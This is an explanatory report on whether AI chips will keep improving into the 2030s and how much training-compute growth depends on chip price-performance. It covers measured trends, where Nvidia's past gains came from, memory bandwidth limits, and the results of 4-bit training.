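# Will chips keep improving into the 2030s, and how much does the growth of AI training compute depend on it?

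## How chip performance enters training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, and training means repeatedly running text through the model and correcting those numbers slightly each time. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers train models on AI chips, which are processors that specialise in doing many multiplications at once, and now link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips to train a single model.

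Since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year. Chips improved, but most of the growth came from developers buying many more of them and training each model for longer. The growth of compute in the 2030s therefore depends only partly on chip progress.

Training compute figures usually cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Counted this way, compute can fall from one model to the next. GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

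### Two formulas

The first way to write training compute is physical:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × duration

Peak FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. Real runs fall well short of it because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its methods, gives 30–50% of peak as typical for large runs. The guide uses ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model, as an example. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% of peak, and with 86,400 seconds in a day, the training compute comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

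The second way is financial:

training compute = spending × operations per dollar

The two formulas agree if the developer spreads the price of its chips over their working life. Suppose a chip costs *p* dollars, lasts *L* years and has a peak speed *P*, and a run uses *N* chips for a time *T* at a share *U* of peak. The run's part of the chip bill is *N* × *p* × *T*/*L*, and each dollar buys *P* × *U* × *L*/*p* operations. When these are multiplied, *p* and *L* cancel, leaving the physical formula, *N* × *P* × *U* × *T*.

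In the financial version, spending replaces both the number of chips and the duration. The chip enters as *P*/*p*, its price-performance, measured in operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar of chip price. Epoch AI calculates training costs in roughly this way and finds that only about half the money goes to AI chips. The rest goes to other hardware and energy, so a chip that is twice as fast for the same price does not quite halve the cost of a run unless the other items get cheaper too.

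### From transistors to operations

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together form a logic gate, whose output is a simple function of its inputs (on only if both inputs are on, for example). Hundreds or thousands of logic gates form a circuit that multiplies two binary numbers and adds the result to a running total. The circuit can take in new numbers at each tick of a clock signal. The V100 has 640 blocks of such circuits. Each block completes 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick, each step counts as two operations, and the clock ticks 1.53 billion times a second. Multiplying these figures gives the 125 trillion FLOP/s used in the ImageGPT calculation.

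A designer can raise that product by fitting in more circuits or by running the clock faster. Using shorter numbers also helps, because a multiplier for 8-bit numbers needs fewer transistors than one for 16-bit numbers. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's throughput, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. A designer can also use more silicon. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes how factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, layer by layer, and cut the wafers into pieces. Advanced packaging then joins several pieces, side by side or in a stack, so that they work as one processor.

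Three measures of chip progress are easy to confuse. Transistor density is the number of transistors per unit of chip area, energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, and price-performance is computing performance per dollar. All three rose together for several decades, so people still use "Moore's law" loosely for all of them. Strictly, the term refers only to the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years.

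Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set out in 1974, explains why denser chips used to be faster and more efficient as well. The energy needed to switch a transistor once is roughly proportional to *C* × *V*², where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage) and *V* is the voltage. If every dimension and the voltage shrink by a factor *k*, *C* falls by *k* and *V*² by *k*², so each switch takes *k*³ times less energy. The same area also fits *k*² times as many transistors, and each can switch *k* times faster. A chip of the same size can therefore do *k*³ times as much switching with the same power, or about 2.7 times as much when *k* = 1.4.

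This stopped in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank, because transistors built for lower voltages leak too much current when they are off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink doubles the number of transistors but cuts the energy per event by only a factor of 1.4, so power per unit area rises by a factor of 1.4 even if clock speed doesn't increase. Density can therefore keep rising faster than energy efficiency.

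Price-performance can change at a different rate from both, since it also depends on the cost of a wafer, the memory and packaging around the silicon, and the seller's margin. In Epoch AI's price data for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Part of that gap arises because Google's price is what it pays its manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's includes a large profit. Faster chips also usually cost more. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), speed in a 16-bit format doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s through 2025, while prices doubled about every five years and power draw every fifteen.

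Which measure of chip performance matters most for a training run depends on whether money, electricity or chip supply runs out first. A developer short of money needs better price-performance. A developer with a fixed grid connection needs energy efficiency, because a chip with the same performance and power draw at half the price would not give it any more compute. If factories cannot supply enough wafers, the computing power each wafer yields matters most, which makes transistor density important again.

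### How much of past growth came from better chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of 5 November 2026, reports that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, training costs 3.5× a year, and chip price-performance 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in price-performance gives 5.2× a year, close to the reported growth in compute, as the financial formula requires.

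Because the factors multiply, we calculate their shares of the total from logarithms, which add. The natural logarithm of 1.49 is 0.40 and that of 5 is 1.61, so better chips supplied 25% of the growth. However, the two figures cover different periods. The price-performance figure covers only 2023 to 2025, a short period that included one large jump, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. An older Epoch estimate of 1.35× would make the share 19%. Dividing compute growth by cost growth, which doesn't use the price data, gives 1.43× and a share of 22%. A reasonable estimate is a fifth to a quarter, though the top of the interval would make the share nearly a third.

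The physical formula allows a separate check. Epoch AI took 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest of its time, and fitted a growth rate to every factor:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Duration of the run | 1.53× | 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 27% |

The analysis leaves out the share of peak performance that chips achieve in training. Only 22 models had usable figures, which suggested that this share rose by about 1.1× a year, accounting for about 7% of the growth in training compute.

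Unlike the 25% above, the 27% here counts all the speed that chips gained, regardless of what buyers paid for it. Data on whole computing clusters show how much this can matter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading systems grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and 2025, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing 1.6×. By that count, better chips supplied half the growth. But the hardware cost of those systems grew 1.9× a year, so performance per dollar rose only about 1.3× a year, which is 30% of the growth. The lower figure is more appropriate when money is the constraint.

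None of these splits shows how much developers would have spent if chips had been worse. They might have spent less, since each dollar would have bought a weaker model, or more, to keep up with rivals. The splits also apply only to a period when spending grew very quickly. If budgets grow more slowly while chips improve at the same pace, training compute will grow more slowly, and better chips will account for a larger share of that growth.

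### Why longer runs are nearly used up

A third of past growth came from longer training runs, and that source is nearly exhausted. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard argument for a limit on run length. A developer with a fixed budget wants the most compute by a deadline. Starting later lets it buy better chips but leaves them less time to run. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate *g* per year, delaying the start by a month improves price-performance by a fraction of about *g*/12 and shortens the run by a month. The two effects balance when the run lasts 1/*g* years, which was about 3.6 years with the 2022 estimate of *g* = 0.28.

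Training methods also improve, and a developer who starts late can use the better ones. Adding that rate to *g* makes the best run much shorter. In its update, Epoch AI assumes that each year training methods become three times as efficient and chips improve 1.35× (continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30). The limit is then 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with an interval of 6 to 14 months. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. At that rate it would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

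By the same formula, a halt in chip progress would make only slightly longer training runs worthwhile. If chips stopped improving but methods kept improving threefold a year, the limit would rise from 8.6 months to about 11, a one-time gain of 27%.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme at Epoch, argues that developers do not plan this way. Across 95 training runs, the chips were on average two and a half years old, so it is unlikely that anyone was timing runs around new hardware. The theory also ignores that developers can keep using their chips after a run ends. The post is more than 95% confident that the theory is wrong about past decisions, but finds most of its upper limits on run length plausible, because the longest run in the data lasted six months. In a reply on the same page, Epoch concedes that developers mostly weigh further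 improvement against the drawbacks of a late release, but still expects a ceiling of about a year.

The limit on training run length seems likely to hold even if the theory behind it is wrong, because competition also gives developers a reason to finish early. The past trend could not last anyway, since at 1.4× a year, run length would go from nine months to more than twenty years within a decade. If run length stops growing and nothing else speeds up to compensate, growth in training compute falls from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Keeping it at 5× would take faster growth in the number of chips or in the performance of each chip.

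Using a larger share of chips' peak performance can add little to the growth of training compute. A run at 40% of peak could increase its compute at most 2.5-fold, and only once. Larger runs also make high shares harder to reach, because more chips have to exchange more data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology and a three-month limit on training time, runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP cannot use their chips efficiently. That is about forty times the estimated compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Companies could perhaps gain more by giving their largest training runs a larger share of their chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. But developers also need that capacity for experiments and paying users, and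 shifting it to training is likewise a one-time gain.

### Three grades of change

Whether chips can keep improving "without a breakthrough" depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Sorting possible changes by how far each is from factory production helps clarify this.

- A scheduled improvement is a change that a manufacturer has put on a dated production plan. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, announced in April 2025 that its A14 process node would enter production in 2028. (A process node is a named generation of manufacturing; the name is a label and not a measured length.)
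- An undemonstrated improvement is a change that works in a laboratory but that nobody yet makes in volume. The main example is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Silicon logic needs two types of transistor, which today sit side by side; a CFET puts one on top of the other, so that the pair takes up less area.
- A new device type replaces the silicon transistor, or conventional digital electronics altogether. A transistor that carries its current through carbon nanotubes would be one.

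Only a new device type counts as a fundamental breakthrough here, and by that standard the CFET is an ordinary if difficult improvement. It is still a silicon switch, it works on the same principle as its predecessors, and existing circuit designs broadly carry over. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have all built working examples. The case for calling it a breakthrough rests on the difficulty of manufacturing it. Factories would have to build and wire one transistor directly above another, billions of times per chip, with almost no defects, and a laboratory sample is little evidence that they can do so at a price customers will pay. A forecast that assumes no breakthroughs must end with the last generation of side-by-side transistors if the CFET counts as one, but can otherwise extend several generations further.

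## What measured trends in AI chips show

Published estimates of how fast AI chips have improved range from 8% to 138% a year. They differ mostly because studies count different things as improvement.

### Performance per dollar since 2023

The growth rate of 1.49× a year in the previous section comes from an Epoch AI study of chip performance per dollar. The study covers 24 chips for which Epoch AI had estimates of both sales and prices. Most of the spending went to Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that most AI developers use), but the list also includes chips from Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Chinese designer Cambricon. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the performance of all the chips sold and divided it by the total spent on them in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that sold in larger numbers count for more.

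Performance here means bit-operations per second, a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores the same as one that does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations. Switching to values with fewer bits usually leaves the score unchanged.

On this measure, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in late 2025. Epoch AI fitted a trend of 49% growth a year to the twelve quarters, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. But performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, and then roughly doubled each year.

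The sales data show why. In the second quarter of 2024, about 70% of spending went to Nvidia's H100 and H200, from a generation introduced in 2022, so a dollar bought little more than it had a year earlier. By the end of 2025, those two chips accounted for 1% of spending, and the GB200 and GB300, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, accounted for 79%. In late 2024, when both were on sale, a GB200 gave 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. By comparison, an H100 in early 2023 gave only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100, which dates from 2020.

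Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with the P100, an Nvidia chip from 2016. The GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance at 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. Over nine years, that is also an improvement of 49% a year. Two chips are weak evidence of a trend, but the comparison suggests that the jump after mid-2024 was not far out of line with the previous decade.

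### Nvidia's GPUs since 2007

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by the research group MIT FutureTech, covers a longer period and a narrower range of chips. The group collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacenter GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025, and fitted a constant growth rate to each characteristic. Each model counts once, regardless of how many units Nvidia sold.

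| Characteristic | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years | 41% |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years | 31% |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.29 years | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years | 8% |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years | n/a |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 years | n/a |

The 16-bit row mixes two kinds of chip. Nvidia's datacenter GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so for older models the study uses 32-bit speed. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, the blocks of multiply-and-add circuits described earlier for the V100. In the best chips, the two changes together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Spread over eighteen years, that increase alone amounts to growth of 14% a year.

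Power grew more slowly than price, so energy efficiency rose faster than price-performance. Dividing the growth in 16-bit speed by the growth in rated power gives about 55% more operations per joule each year, against 41% more per dollar. A developer short of electricity has therefore gained more from new chips than one short of money. (Rated power is only a rough guide to what a chip draws in use.)

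### How well the two studies agree

The MIT FutureTech figures are consistent with each other. If chips get 62% faster and 15% more expensive each year, performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.62/1.15 = 1.41, which matches the direct estimate of 41% a year. The direct estimate uses data on fewer chips, because Nvidia rarely publishes prices and the group had to drop about a third of the GPUs.

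Inflation explains some of the difference from Epoch AI's 49%. The MIT FutureTech study uses launch prices without adjusting them for inflation, and on that basis Epoch AI's growth rate is 45%. Adjusting the MIT FutureTech figure instead would raise it from 41% to about 44%, since US consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025. Either way, the gap is four or five percentage points, well within Epoch AI's interval.

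The choice of number format makes a larger difference. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles speed, but the B300 does 3.1 times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit operations (14,000 trillion versus 4,500 trillion). Its score in bit-operations, which multiplies operations by bits, is therefore 56,000 trillion at 4 bits and 36,000 trillion at 8 bits.

Epoch AI appears to use the 4-bit score for the GB300, which has the same silicon. The P100 does about 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 304 trillion bit-operations per second. The 4-bit score is 184 times that and the 8-bit score is 118 times, so only the 4-bit score fits "roughly 200". Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed would cut its performance per dollar by about a third, and refitting Epoch AI's quarterly data with that change gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. The 49% rate applies to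 developers who can train with 4-bit numbers, and the 40% rate to those who need 8 or 16 bits.

### Why other estimates are lower or higher

Epoch AI's older estimates were lower. Its 2022 study of GPU prices found that operations per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, which is growth of 32% a year. This is equivalent to the continuous rate of 0.28 used in the original argument about the longest training run. The MIT FutureTech study quotes a later Epoch AI estimate of 30% a year for 16-bit speed per dollar, and gives two reasons why its own estimate is higher.

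One is the choice of chips. Epoch AI works from its *Machine learning hardware* dataset, which includes chips that developers used to train notable models and others that manufacturers clearly built for machine learning. At the time of the comparison, it covered about 170 devices. Many were seldom used, but each counted as much as a standard Nvidia GPU. Weighting by sales is better for forecasting training compute because it reflects which chips developers bought.

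The other reason, which is harder to settle, is that the older Epoch AI analyses fitted separate trends to ordinary circuits and tensor cores, so neither trend included the jump from one to the other. MIT FutureTech pooled the two because they compete for space on the same chip. Pooling gives the more accurate history, but if designers can make that switch only once, the separate trends may be a better guide to the future.

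The highest estimate is "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to a 2024 version, Nvidia's chips improved 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% a year. That figure compares 16-bit operations on the P100 with 4-bit operations on the B200 of 2024, and includes a shortcut that doubles the B200's speed when half of the numbers are zero. The shorter numbers account for a factor of four and the shortcut for a factor of two. Without them, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, which still includes the gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

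Looking only at the fastest chips can mislead too. Nvidia's top GPU got 69% faster each year, compared with 62% for the whole range, but its price rose 23% a year, compared with 15%. Its performance per dollar therefore grew two or three percentage points more slowly. One company's growth rate also doesn't always measure progress at the frontier. AMD's best chip had a fifth of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's in 2017 and was 12% faster in 2025, so AMD's trend is steeper largely because it was catching up.

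### Memory has fallen behind

These rates are all for computing speed. A chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on, mostly from separate memory chips beside the processor. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a chip can fetch per second, has grown far more slowly than computing speed, so the number of 16-bit operations a chip can do in the time it takes to fetch one byte has risen 32.5% a year, according to the MIT FutureTech study.

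The P100 could do about 26 operations for each byte it fetched. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 as fetching 8 trillion bytes and doing 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. If the rate halves each time the number of bits doubles, the B200 can do 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 280 per byte.

A chip can use all those operations only if it reuses each number often enough. Multiplying two square grids of numbers, each *n* by *n*, takes about 2*n*³ operations. At best, the chip moves each of the 3*n*² numbers (two inputs and a result) only once. Each 16-bit number takes two bytes, so the chip moves 6*n*² bytes and does *n*/3 operations per byte. The grids need to be about 80 numbers wide to keep a P100 busy and about 840 wide for a B200.

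Training usually meets this threshold because it processes thousands of words at once, but writing a reply for one user does not. To produce each word, the chip must fetch every number in the model and use it for only one multiplication and one addition, which works out to one operation per byte. A B200 working this way would run at less than 1% of its peak speed. Operators avoid this by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each number it fetches in more calculations.

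The memory gap has therefore hurt training less than the growth rates might suggest. The share of peak performance that large training runs achieve has, if anything, risen slightly. But another ten years of growth at 32.5% a year would raise the necessary width 17-fold, to about 14,000. At that size, even training might often have to wait for memory. Using numbers that take up fewer bytes would ease the problem.

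An earlier Epoch AI study found a smaller gap between growth in computing speed and growth in memory bandwidth. According to an excerpt on Longterm Wiki, computing speed doubles every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years, so operations per byte grow only about 14% a year. The gap is probably smaller because the older study treated tensor cores separately.

Over ten years, growth of 41% a year gives a buyer about 30 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar, while growth of 8% a year gives only about twice as much memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's price-performance series cannot show this gap because it treats the H100 and H200 as one chip, even though the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

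### Measuring chips by the work they do

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference (running a finished model) can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests. The index therefore accounts for memory and for communication between chips.

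Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) models agentic work, in which an AI system carries out a long task, such as programming, in many steps. Long tasks need a lot of memory because the chip has to store intermediate results for all the text so far. In its model, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for this work, but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. The two chips came out about three years apart, so capacity per chip for agentic work grew about 2.9× a year, while 8-bit speed grew about 1.36× a year.

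Some of this gain comes from how manufacturers connect chips. Nvidia sells the same silicon in systems that closely link 72 chips and in systems that link eight. In the index, each chip in the 72-chip system has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in the eight-chip system.

The growth rate of the total supply also depends on how it is measured. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6×. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Dividing the first by the second cancels that growth and shows that each unit of 8-bit computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier.

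A benchmark on real hardware shows a gain similar in size to these modeled results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H100's generation. NVIDIA sells these systems and is reporting its best result, so typical gains may be smaller.

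Inference performance also depends heavily on how operators use a chip. Nexithon Technologies cites tests of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. When handling 1,536 requests at once, a system produced about 48,900 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, but each user received only 32. With five requests, the system produced about 800 tokens per second and each user received 161. In another test, the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius added shared flash storage to a server with eight B300 chips, so it could look up earlier results instead of recalculating them. Output per chip rose 3.7-fold. Part of the growth in inference capacity therefore comes from software and storage, and that part can continue even if chips stop improving.

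These inference figures cannot be used directly to forecast training compute, which is measured in operations. Better memory and faster links increase the number of operations only by letting chips run closer to their peak speed, and, as noted earlier, there is little left to gain there. These improvements may matter more for reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model writes many answers and learns from how well they score, because much of that work is inference.

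### How far the trends can be extended

Over ten years, the 90% interval around Epoch AI's trend runs from a 22-fold to a 160-fold gain in performance per dollar. Even this wide range probably understates the uncertainty. It reflects how far the twelve quarters scatter around a fitted line, but those quarters contain only one full change of chip generation, so they are weak evidence of whether the next change will bring a similar gain. Someone who fitted a line to the data available in mid-2024 would have found growth of 6% a year and predicted less than half the performance per dollar that buyers got at the end of 2025.

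Another change of generation is now under way. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped about 65% more Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, with twice the total computing power, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful. Vera Rubin is also arriving. Complete sales and price estimates for these chips will help show whether the Blackwell jump was typical.

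The eighteen years of Nvidia data are better evidence that progress can last, because they cover about a dozen chip designs. But a fitted growth rate does not separate gains that engineers can repeat from gains available only once, such as the first tensor cores. According to the MIT FutureTech study, Intel's desktop chips improved slightly faster in the late 1990s than the 69% a year measured for Nvidia's best GPUs. A trend fitted in 2000 would have looked at least as solid as today's, but Dennard scaling, which had made much of that progress possible, ended within a few years.

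## Where past chip gains came from, and which can be repeated

Nvidia's best AI chip became about a thousand times faster between 2012 and 2022, and only a small part of the gain came from better manufacturing. The usual breakdown comes from Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist. His *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) compared the K20X, which did 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, which did 4,000 trillion, and attributed the difference to four factors. He extended the breakdown to the Blackwell generation in a May 2026 lecture, transcribed as *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

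| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 32× |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | about 13× |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Two dies in one chip | n/a | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× |

Dally gave no figure for instructions in 2026, so the factor of 13 is the thousandfold gain divided by the other factors. On a logarithmic scale, formats account for 40% of the thousandfold gain, instructions for 37%, manufacturing for 13% and sparsity for 10%.

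The total is for peak inference speed, according to Nvidia's write-up of the talk (Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*). Training speed has increased less, mainly because training rarely benefits from sparsity.

### Shorter numbers

A digital multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. It combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other and adds the results, so a multiplier for *n*-bit numbers needs roughly *n*² small circuits. Halving the number of bits cuts the multiplier's area to about a quarter. In Dally's figures for an older 45 nm process, an 8-bit integer multiplier takes up 282 square micrometres and a 32-bit one 3,495, about 12 times as much.

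The same rule applies to floating-point numbers, but only their significant digits count, because only those go through the multiplier. Some of the other bits form an exponent, which sets the scale. A 32-bit number has 24 significant bits and a 16-bit number has 11, so the multiplier areas should differ by a factor of (24/11)², or about 4.8, which is close to the 4.7 from Dally's figures.

When numbers use fewer bits, a whole chip gains less than its multipliers do. The wires and memories that deliver the numbers shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, and the circuits that add up the products hardly shrink at all. *CertiSum* (2026) notes that the standard for one 4-bit format recommends 32-bit results, because sums in a short format lose too much accuracy. The H100 therefore does only twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

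The split between formats and instructions depends partly on how the gains are counted. Dally credits formats with a factor of 16 because each halving of the bit width cuts the energy per multiplication fourfold. The Next Platform, reporting the same thousandfold gain, counts the move from 32 to 8 bits as 4× and assigns 100× to chip design. On a logarithmic scale, that lowers the formats' share of the growth from 40% to 20%.

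### Matrix units

Before a processor can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers involved. Dally estimates that these steps use about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on a 45 nm process. A 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so a GPU that did them one at a time would use twenty times as much energy on preparation as on arithmetic.

Nvidia responded by making each instruction do more arithmetic. The V100's tensor cores multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers and add the result to a third. Each of the 16 results takes four multiplications and four additions, so one instruction performs 128 operations. The arithmetic uses 110 picojoules and the preparation still uses 30, so the energy per operation falls from about 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14. Peak speed rose from 21 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 125 trillion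 on the V100 a year later.

Little more can be gained this way. Dally said in 2026 that preparation takes up about 11% in the GPUs Nvidia now ships. Eliminating it would make them at most about 12% more efficient.

### Sparsity

Many of the weights in a trained model (the numbers adjusted during training) are close to zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. Skipping zeros wherever they fall is difficult because the hardware runs fastest when numbers arrive in a regular order. Dally described one of his own research chips, SCNN, as almost exactly the wrong approach because it multiplied all the non-zero values together and then spent too much energy sorting the results.

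Since 2020 Nvidia's chips have instead used a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four weights must be zero. The chip stores the other two weights and their positions, uses the positions to select the matching inputs, and does half the multiplications.

A developer normally trains the full model, then sets the smaller weights to zero and trains a little more to repair the damage. By then, most of the training computation is done. Using the pattern from the start is harder because the important weights change during training. The backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights, also uses the grid of weights by column instead of by row, and a grid with two zeros in every four weights along its rows may not have the same pattern along its columns.

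Even if developers solved these problems, sparse weights would make training at most 1.5 times as fast. Each training step needs three large multiplications per layer, and only two of them use the weights. The third combines inputs with corrections. If the two that use the weights take half as long, the total time falls by a third. Dally lists two future directions, sparser patterns and zeros in the inputs as well as the weights, but both face the same problem of irregularity.

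### Manufacturing, die area and power

Dally estimates that manufacturing improved performance per watt threefold over twelve years, or about 10% a year. The spacing of the metal wires on the chip shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, even though the numbers in the process node names fell from 28 to 4, a factor of seven.

*Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reaches a similarly low figure by a different method. It models a chip moved from a 12 nm process to a 3 nm one and finds that typical AI work runs at most 2.9 times faster, whereas three doublings would make it eight times faster. However, the model assumes that memory bandwidth stays the same. Memory limits about a quarter of the work in that example, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would give less than a fourfold speed-up. The arithmetic itself gets 14.5 times faster, but a chip with a fixed power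 supply would gain less, because the same circuit at 3 nm still uses 43% as much power as it does at 12 nm. Operations per joule therefore rise about 2.3-fold, which is closer to Dally's estimate.

Designers have also made chips larger and supplied them with more power. In *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues (2019) examined 1,929 GPUs released since 2000. They found that clock speeds had tripled, the largest dies (single pieces of silicon) had grown, and the power of flagship models had doubled from about 150 to 300 watts.

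Die growth has since run into the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. On today's machines, that is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's largest dies are already close to that size, so each Blackwell chip consists of two joined dies. This doubles the chip's speed but also its silicon, so it does not raise the computing power of a wafer and does little for performance per dollar.

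Chips have kept drawing more power. The A100 of 2020 draws 400 watts and does 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, according to slides from a 2022 Dally talk on an ACM site. The H100 draws 700 watts and does 2,000 trillion, which makes it 3.2 times as fast but only 1.8 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the speedup came from drawing more power.

Dally's breakdown has no separate factor for power. A chip's speed is its operations per joule multiplied by its watts, and the H100 draws at least 2.3 times as much power as the flagships of 2012. Operations per joule therefore rose at most about 430-fold over the decade. Since Dally attributes his largest factors to energy savings, at least one of them is probably too high.

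### How well 4-bit training works

Developers have already moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and then 8-bit training. Blackwell chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers, at twice the 8-bit speed on the GB200 and three times on the GB300. Whether that helps depends on how much accuracy a model loses when trained in 4-bit.

A 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. To cover a wider range, 4-bit formats use a shared scale factor for each small group of numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses groups of 16, and the open standard MXFP4 uses groups of 32. Each scale factor takes 8 bits, which raises the average size of a number to 4.5 bits in NVFP4 and 4.25 bits in MXFP4.

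In 2023 Dally warned that accuracy would "drop precipitously" if chips simply went from 8 bits to 4, The Next Platform reported. Nvidia's solution includes the shared scale factors and clipping, which treats rare extreme values as if they were smaller. The 15 available values can then be spaced more closely where most of the numbers lie. Dally estimates that clipping adds the equivalent of nearly two bits of precision.

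Several groups have since tested 4-bit training at scale. They compare loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with that of a model trained in a longer format. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) covered the first run over trillions of tokens, and the company then used the method for a flagship open model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Smaller tests include *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) and a comparison of methods by Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*

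| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Baseline | Extra loss in 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | 8-bit | under 1%, then about 1.5% at the end |
| *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* | 16 billion | 160 billion | 16-bit | 0.61% (8-bit: 0.29%) |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 1.2% |
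| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | 16-bit | under 0.4% |

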